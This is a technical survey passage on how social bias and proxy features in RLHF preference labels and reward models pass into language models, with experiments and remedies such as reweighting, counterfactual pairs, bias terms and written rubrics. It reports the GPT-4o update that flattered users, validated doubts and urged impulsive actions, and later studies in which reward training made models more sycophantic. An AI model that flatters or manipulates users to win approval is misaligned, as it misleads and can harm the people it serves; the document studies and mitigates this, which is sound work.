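The best-known case in a released product involved user ratings instead of annotators' labels. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

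OpenAI had combined several sources of reward in training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

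OpenAI tested the sycophantic model before releasing it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. A few expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the user results. This looks more like bias amplification than overoptimisation, because the model apparently did please the people whose approval the training rewarded.

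The case is not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and did not publish results for a version without the ratings. The case concerns agreement with individual users, not the treatment of social groups. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post about the same update, touches on that wider problem when it says that a single default personality can't suit every preference among the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

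### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, but it learns from the same labels and from any bias in them. The method turns the formula for the best policy around, so that the policy's own probabilities define the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each prompt

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the two policies and the labels. If 76% of labels favour A, the loss is lowest when β times the change in the log odds equals 1.15. Starting from equal odds, the policy again writes A 76% of the time with β = 1, and 99% of the time with β = 0.25. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite research that found overoptimisation in methods of this kind.

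In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used DPO to test whether the choice of annotators changes the resulting model. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on answers to prompts about gender, and trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and using white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7 points. Women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than men's.

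These differences are small, and members of the same group often disagreed with one another. The differences also don't show that one group's ratings are better. Black participants rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so the two groups may have applied different standards.

### Experiments that change the reward

The clearest evidence about reward models comes from training the same language model on different rewards. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the reward head of a 7-billion-parameter reward model to make its scores depend less on superficial features such as length and agreement with the user. They trained two small language models with the original and the edited version. Another language model scored the results on several qualities, including unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, for which lower scores are better.

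| Policy | Reward model | Average words | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before training | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Both policies became wordier and more sycophantic when trained with the original reward model. With the edited one, sycophancy fell below its starting level and quality was as good or better. The differences in sycophancy are a few hundredths, and there are only two policies, but the runs differed only in the reward model.

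*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on gender bias. A language model had to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers varied the person's name and pronouns and kept everything else the same. They flipped a growing share of the preference labels that went against the stereotype, trained ordinary reward models on the resulting labels, and fine-tuned language models on the answers that those reward models scored highest.

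The more labels the researchers flipped, the more often the resulting models recommended stereotypical jobs. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Results were similar across three language models. The experiment traces a known bias from labels to behaviour, though the bias was artificial. The training also selected from a fixed set of answers, so the results don't show what happens when a policy keeps generating new answers to get a higher reward.

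In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, used reinforcement learning and added no bias. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man, and kept the pairs that should get the same answer. To start with as little bias as possible, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on conversations that never mentioned people. They then trained it for 1,000 steps using an open Skywork reward model.

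The answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. The gap widened on a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The answers also differed more in advice, tone and assumptions about a person's abilities, according to language models used as judges.

The training method, GRPO, subtracts each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers, as NVIDIA's team did, so a constant added whenever the prompt mentions one group cancels out. But if the reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt names one group and a plain list higher when it names another, the policy learns to answer the two groups differently. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model scored the same answer higher under prompts that mentioned white people or men. The effect was larger for answers that the policy had written for those prompts, and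 subtracting the average doesn't remove that extra difference.

Some of the widening may have come from longer and more elaborate answers. However, the researchers also tried objectives that used the same reward model but compared the two prompts in each pair. The gaps still grew under all of these objectives, but they were smaller at a similar reward. Part of the increase therefore seems to come from the ordinary way of using the reward.

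### Uneven effects in released models

Experiments like these use small models and short training runs. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) instead compared released models at successive stages of training. Its evidence is more mixed, and much of the unevenness it found appeared before preference training.

The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one person describes a secret word and another guesses it. Language models had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Before fine-tuning, the models were right about 5–8% of the time in every dialect. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on all three, but it widened the gap between dialects from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. In one model, that stage raised accuracy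 by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training had much smaller effects, although one model made a further significant gain only on American English.

The effects on other languages were often positive. On a reading test in nine languages, accuracy rose for most and never fell significantly. Ryan and colleagues attribute much of this to fine-tuning data that was meant to be English but was 13.1% other languages. Results on a second test were more mixed, and every chat model got worse at Bengali, which was almost absent from the data the researchers could inspect.

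The models' opinions shifted towards those of Americans. Before it was trained for chat, Llama 2 agreed slightly more with Nigerian survey respondents than with American ones, by 2.5 points. The chat version agreed more with the Americans, by 3.5 points. Agreement with Americans also rose relative to Jordan and China, but not relative to Germany or Australia. The researchers couldn't tell how much of Llama 2's shift was due to preference training, because Meta had not released the intermediate version. Llama 2 was also the only one of the four chat models trained on human preference labels, while the others learned from GPT-4's choices.

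The same study contains the clearest case of a bias that did not pass from the reward model to the policy. Ryan and colleagues gave the Starling reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score 181 countries as answers. On average, it scored the United States above 99.4% of the others, and its ranking closely matched American opinion polls (correlation 0.85 to 0.93). Yet the language model trained with it ranked countries much as it had before that training. According to the researchers, preference training probably included few such questions, so the reward never influenced the answers.

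*Aligning to What?* (2025) reports a second negative result, this time on racial bias. Researchers trained language models to be less harmful, then tested them for covert bias, which can appear when a text is in African American English but doesn't mention race. The models had already acquired this bias in pretraining, and RLHF did not meaningfully change it, whatever the method, dataset or starting model. Supervised fine-tuning before RLHF seemed to make the bias harder to change. Auditing only the reward model would therefore miss bias that a policy acquired in its own pretraining.

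Gaebler and colleagues' result for films shows that a learned bias can spread beyond the training prompts. This is compatible with the Starling result, because the labels in the film study contained a strong bias on closely related recommendations, while the Starling policy may have been trained on almost no relevant prompts. Nobody has established how closely related the prompts must be for a bias to spread.

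### Harm inferred from scores

Much of the research on biased reward models measures their scores but not their effect on the language models trained with them. Elle's survey study warns that reward models could spread social bias to language models, but measures only how reward models score opinions and stereotypes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. It says this can push RLHF towards familiar phrasing instead of real quality, which is a plausible prediction about training but not a measured effect on a policy. Mire and colleagues also infer from scores that dialect speakers would get replies in standard English.

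Such predictions are more convincing for some biases than for others. Every reward model tested in *The Dialect Tax* changed its preference between dialect and standard English from task to task. A developer therefore can't use an average penalty for dialect to predict which way a policy will move on a particular kind of question.

A bias in the scores can change a policy directly only if the reward model scores two kinds of answer to the same prompt differently, the old policy sometimes writes both kinds, and training includes prompts where this difference appears. A developer can check all three conditions before training by sampling, say, 64 answers to each of several hundred real prompts and scoring them. Best-of-*n* selection from the same samples gives a rough preview of which way the policy will move. To measure the harm, the developer has to train the policy and compare its answers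 before and after, separately for each group.

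## Reducing the bias and what each remedy costs

A developer can try to reduce bias by changing the labels, the loss, the finished reward model or the design of the whole system. Most remedies address only one cause of bias. For example, recruiting a broader group of annotators won't remove a prejudice that the broader group shares.

### Recruiting and reweighting annotators

If a group gave too few labels, the most direct remedy is to recruit more of its members. The developer chooses a target population, such as adults in the countries where people will use the language model, and fills quotas for age, ethnicity and other attributes. This adds information that no later correction can supply, but it takes time and money and requires asking labelers for personal details. Quotas usually apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the right shares of women and of people over 65 but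 include hardly any women over 65.

If the labels already exist, the developer can reweight them by multiplying each label's loss by

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the labels

Suppose a group supplies 20 of 1,000 labels but makes up 20% of the target population. Its labels get a weight of 10, and all others get 0.82. This corrects the skew on average, but the result becomes less certain because 20 labels now carry a fifth of the total weight. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with

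effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

which is 377 here. If the developer wanted the group to count for half of the total, its weight would be 25 and the effective number would fall to 78. A careless annotator who gave five of the 20 labels would then account for an eighth of the total weight. Capping the weights limits this problem but lets some of the skew back in.

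In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared the two approaches on PRISM, with US adults as the target population. To draw one panel of 145 people, they borrowed a method for choosing citizens' assemblies, a lottery over panels that meet quotas on seven attributes. They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO: one on the panel's 5,737 pairs, one on all 57,750 pairs with each person weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery, and one on all the pairs without weights.

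To judge the results, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions about these principles. The panel version beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of comparisons, while the reweighted version beat it in only 52.0%.

This seems to favour a small representative group over a large reweighted one, but other factors may explain the result. Sana and colleagues prove that the panel's loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the reweighted loss. Both methods therefore target the same balance of opinion, and the difference must come from something else. They drew only one panel, so the difference may be partly luck. The panel version also trained on its data about 20 times, compared with twice for the reweighted one, although the ranking stayed the same when they shortened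 the panel version's training. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US study, so it matched American demographics without being mostly American. Sana and colleagues also call quotas imperfect proxies for values.

Even with representative labels, a single score still sides with the majority when groups disagree.

### Counterfactual pairs

When the labels favour a proxy feature such as jargon, the developer can add pairs in which the answer with that feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary chat comparisons, which required no new human labels.

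Averaged over five features, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original models favoured lists and flattery no more than people did. This is likely because the added feature is always in the losing response, so a reward model trained on these pairs learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. To teach the model to ignore a feature, half of the new pairs should have the feature in the winner and the other half should have it in the loser.

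The same method could work for social features, which this experiment didn't cover. Dialect speakers could rewrite the winning answer in some pairs and the losing answer in others, with the labels unchanged. If the bias depends on the group that a prompt mentions, the developer can copy a labelled pair, change the group and keep the label. Demir and colleagues found this kind of bias in a reward model that favoured answers tailored to the race or gender in the prompt. Someone still has to decide when the group should make no difference, since good advice about a rash may depend on skin colour.

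### Separating bias from quality in the loss

A developer can also leave the labels alone and estimate the annotators' bias during training. In BA-DPO, Ferrara and colleagues give each annotator a number, θ (theta), for how strongly that person favours a feature the developer has named. The loss for a pair becomes

loss = −log sigmoid(reward gap + θ × (feature in chosen − feature in rejected))

where "feature" is 1 for an answer that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose the reward gap is 0.5 and θ is 1. If only the chosen answer has the feature, bias explains part of the choice, and the size of the gradient falls from 0.38 to 0.18. If only the rejected answer has it, the annotator chose against their own bias, and the gradient rises to 0.62. The developer discards the θ values after training.

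In the experiment with signed answers, ordinary DPO had raised the probability of a favoured kind of name from about 0.5 to at least 0.96. The new loss removed 81–95% of that shift. On real labels from 227 annotators, ordinary DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the bias term removed about half of that increase. It is unclear whether half is the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better. The method adds almost no computation. A single θ for the whole pool worked about as well as one per annotator, so the developer doesn't need to know who gave each label. All the experiments used DPO, but Ferrara and colleagues point out that the same term can go into a reward model's loss.

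Labels can't separate a shared bias from real quality, so the bias can still enter the reward even though the loss has a term for it. In the experiments most of it went into θ, but this depended on how training proceeded. When each annotator had a separate θ and there was no shared parameter for the pool's average, the mean of the θs moved more slowly by a factor equal to the number of annotators, which left more time for the bias to enter the reward.

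By default, the trained policy uses the feature about as often as the old policy did, so it keeps any bias the old policy had. The developer can set a different target, such as using both kinds of name equally often, but can't tell from the labels which target is right.

The developer also has to name every feature that matters, because bias toward an omitted one can still increase. At its published strength, an older method that corrects only for length cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, from 58% before preference training to 70%.

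### Protecting the group with the worst fit

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a small group contributes little to that average. A worst-group objective instead minimises the loss of whichever group the reward model currently fits worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this idea to the policy. It fits a reward model for each group and trains the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, with the usual KL penalty. The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, where the egalitarian rule holds that society should do as well as possible by its worst-off member.

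A worst-group objective, which minimizes the highest loss of any group, can leave a reward model with no preference between two answers. If 90% of one group and 20% of another choose answer A, the highest group loss is smallest at a reward gap of zero, however few people the second group contains. If the groups agree on A but by different margins, 90% and 60%, the best gap is 0.41, the same as training on the second group's labels alone would give. A closely divided group can therefore set the gap for everyone, whether its members have mixed opinions or clicked carelessly.

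The policy version also compares average rewards from reward models whose zero points are arbitrary, so its result depends on where those zeros are set. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy in the same example writes A half the time if each group's two scores average zero, 39% of the time if each group's less popular answer scores zero, and 61% of the time if the more popular one does. So the developer has to choose a common scale before "worst-off" has a definite meaning.

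*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the difference between groups in the average probability that the reward model gives to the annotators' actual choices. If the averages differ by more than a set tolerance, training adds a penalty and increases it until the difference is small enough. One variant compares the groups separately on pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks incorrectly. Another compares only people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age for an educational chatbot.

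The remaining difference has a proven upper limit, but part of that limit shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels from the smallest group. Halving that part takes four times as many labels, so the method doesn't remove the need to recruit labelers from that group.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ questions to which the right answer is "unknown". With the basic version of the penalty, the bias score of Google's Gemma 2 2B fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. Two other models improved by two to three points. However, they compared the results with the original language models, not with ordinary reward models trained on the same labels, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM.

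A reward model can also fit both groups equally by fitting both poorly. In the two-group example, the ordinary reward model gives an average probability of 71% to the larger group's choices and 34% to the smaller group's. The averages become equal only when both are 50%.

None of these methods is designed to find a bias that every group has. Ferrara and colleagues tried a standard worst-group method, Group-DRO, on their planted biases, and it removed only 4–18% of the shift.

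### Repairing a finished reward model

Li and colleagues propose a repair called FaRM, for Fair Reward Modeling, that doesn't require the original labels. They take two of the answers that GPT-4o wrote in the voices of different groups and train the reward model to score them alike, by minimising

(1 − λ) × squared difference between the scores + λ × squared change in the model's weights

The second term keeps the model close to its original state. If λ were zero, a model that gave every answer the same score would be a perfect solution. The table shows the average agreement disparity over nine attributes and the accuracy on RewardBench's four categories.

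| | 3B model, before | 3B model, after | 2B model, before | 2B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement disparity | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| Chat | 91.6 | 81.8 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| Chat Hard | 84.9 | 73.9 | 40.8 | 37.8 |
| Safety | 92.7 | 87.5 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| Reasoning | 94.5 | 86.1 | 76.4 | 71.1 |

The 3-billion-parameter model's error rate more than doubled on Chat, from 8.4% to 18.2%, and rose from 15.1% to 26.1% on Chat Hard. Li and colleagues call this loss of accuracy slight, but it is large for a reduction in disparity of 2.4 percentage points, especially as chance accounts for part of the disparity in small groups.

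Encouragingly, FaRM reduced the disparity when tested on the choices of real PRISM participants, even though it was trained on invented views. A less accurate reward model could show a smaller disparity just because its agreement with everyone moves towards 50%. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some of the groups whose choices the model had matched poorly. They also tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, so a developer should expect worse results on new data.

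Equal scores are a defensible goal for questions with no agreed correct answer, such as whether internet gambling should be legal. A reward model that consistently scores the typical view of one religion below another's will teach the policy to take sides. But the two answers can also differ in clarity, quality of argument and factual accuracy, and training the reward model to score them equally teaches it to ignore those differences too. This may be one reason accuracy fell.

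The views also came from GPT-4o. If it writes a stereotyped version of what a Buddhist thinks, FaRM raises the score of the stereotype, and real Buddhists who disagree with one another gain nothing. A better test would use answers that members of each group wrote or approved, matched for accuracy and clarity. Equal scores would then mean the reward model ignores whose opinion it is scoring. Equal scores still wouldn't suit every topic, because some opinions common in one group are hostile to another.

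Changing the prompt would take much less compute than retraining. Elle tested whether telling a reward model about a group makes its scores match that group's opinions. The prompts, which covered 180 groups, described a person ("I was born as a female"), told the model to answer as such a person, or included a survey question about the attribute with its answer. They had statistically significant but small effects on alignment with the groups' opinions (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most reward models matched a group better without the added prompt. On stereotypes, two models became more likely to favour the stereotypical sentence and one became less likely. On this evidence, prompting is not a dependable remedy, though newer reward models may respond differently.

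Another option is a second model that checks for unfair reasoning. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained for decisions such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A language model reasons through the case many times, and answers with fairer reasoning count for more in the final vote. On US court data, this reduced the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants by 25–75%, with no loss of accuracy. However, GPT-4o-mini labelled which reasoning steps in the training data were biased, and its labels matched human judgements on 75% of a sample, while people matched one another on 88%. The method also requires answers that can be counted as votes, so it can't be used for most of what a chat assistant writes.

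### Keeping more than one score

When groups want different things, no correction to a single score can satisfy all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a distribution of scores instead. A wide distribution is a sign that people may disagree about an answer, and the policy can then avoid answers that a substantial minority would strongly dislike. But the developer needs several labels per pair, or a record of who gave each label, to distinguish opposed groups from a mild preference that everyone shares.

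Another alternative is a reward model for each person. Training a separate network for every annotator would take far too much data, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each annotator a personal mix:

reward for one person = sum of (that person's weight × shared reward function)

Each annotator's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. With five shared functions, a thousand annotators need only 5,000 weights in total. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and scores each label with the personal reward model of the annotator who gave it. These models then form a pool from which a jury can be drawn, so the system can still reach a common decision.

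Sorting annotators into types by their labels can fail. Ferrara and colleagues tested a method that does this and trains a policy for each type. Their simulated pool had three types of 20 annotators each, but the method put 54 to 58 of the 60 into one type. It also took five times as many training steps as any other method they tested. Personal rewards don't remove a bias that everyone shares either, because every personal mix can contain it.

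### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also replace some labels with written principles, which a language model applies to the answers. Gaebler and colleagues turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into a rubric of 329 items and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores. The researchers estimated the starting weights from rankings by language models guided by the constitution.

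In an experiment with flipped labels, rubric-based reward models passed on very little of the added gender bias. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the weights can't directly encode a preference for stereotypical jobs, even when the labels favour them. Such a preference could still enter through other items that correlate with it.

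A judge may not follow the principles it is given. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. Because the rubric had a separate item for sycophancy, the researchers could see the problem and add a penalty. After training with the penalty, the policy's rating of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. An ordinary reward model gives only a total score, so the problem would have been harder to find.

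This control requires computing to score dozens of items per answer, and it leaves decisions to fewer people. By changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, Gaebler and colleagues moved two of their three models across at least the full political range of the existing models they compared. Whoever writes the principles and sets the weights can therefore make choices that would otherwise depend on thousands of annotators, though those choices are easier to inspect if the developer publishes them.

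A developer can open the process to the public, as the project behind the 75 American principles did. Its participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The developer still has to decide who may vote and how to combine the votes, and preference labels require the same choices. A rubric also doesn't control behaviours it leaves out, and the experiments didn't test how well a rubric holds up under long reinforcement learning.

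### Whose preferences to aim for

These remedies pursue different goals, and more data can't settle which goal is right.

Following the majority gives the largest number of users the answer they would choose, 76% of them in the two-group example. The developer also doesn't have to collect demographic data or decide which groups count. If everybody must get the same answer, this approach is hard to improve on for low-stakes matters such as default answer length. Padmakumar and colleagues, whose own method follows the majority, acknowledge that such methods can fail to represent minority views fairly.

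Giving groups equal weight makes most sense when the current mix of users is a result of bias. If an assistant works badly for dialect speakers, few of them will keep using it, and a reward model weighted by current users will continue to give their preferences little weight. Equal weighting breaks this cycle, but it also makes the result depend heavily on how groups are defined, because splitting one group into two doubles its weight relative to the others.

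Protecting the worst-off is easiest to justify when mistakes harm a few people badly and help the rest only slightly, as when a chatbot leaves out information about student aid or gives less reliable safety advice to someone who asks in dialect. But doing so in every disagreement can leave everyone with an answer they don't much like. In the two-group example, the policy that does best for the worse-off group writes A half the time, so each group gets its preferred answer only half the time.

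Personal reward models avoid much of the conflict. If each group in the example had its own policy, 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one would get the answer they prefer. Padmakumar and colleagues see steering models toward individuals or communities as a promising alternative to one model for everyone. But this requires personal data, and a model fitted to one user's choices may learn to flatter that user. Personal preferences also can't settle questions that affect other people, so a landlord's preference for stereotypes about tenants doesn't justify giving him an assistant that repeats them.

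A developer can combine these goals, and it would be sensible to choose among them according to the kind of disagreement. Personal models suit matters of taste, such as tone and length. For accuracy and safety, the developer can set a minimum standard for every group. Harm to people outside the conversation calls for a written rule, because the user's preference shouldn't decide it. Contested political and moral questions remain the hardest, and the developer should at least state which target it chose for them.

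### Choosing a first remedy

The audit can suggest where to start. After applying a remedy, the developer should repeat the whole audit, including the accuracy tests. An improvement on one measure is weak evidence that the remedy worked, because Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that biases can cancel each other out and tests can conflict.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreement with a group that gave few labels | Sampling skew | Recruit more of its members, and reweight in the meantime |
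| Low agreement with a group that gave many labels | Real disagreement between groups | Keep separate or personal reward models |
| Higher scores for jargon or padding that people don't prefer | Proxy feature in the labels | Add counterfactual pairs |
| Lower scores for dialect, with annotators from every group choosing standard English | Bias that the annotators share | Add a bias term with a stated target, or a written rule |
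| Errors on dialect that change direction between topics | Too little dialect in the data | Collect labels on dialect text from its speakers |
| Different preferences after a change in how the prompt describes a person | Learned association with a group | Copy labelled pairs with the group changed |
| Different values in two reward models trained on the same labels | Starting model | Change the starting model, or add labels on that subject |
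| Biased policy despite a reward model that passes the audit | The policy's own earlier training | Correct the policy directly |
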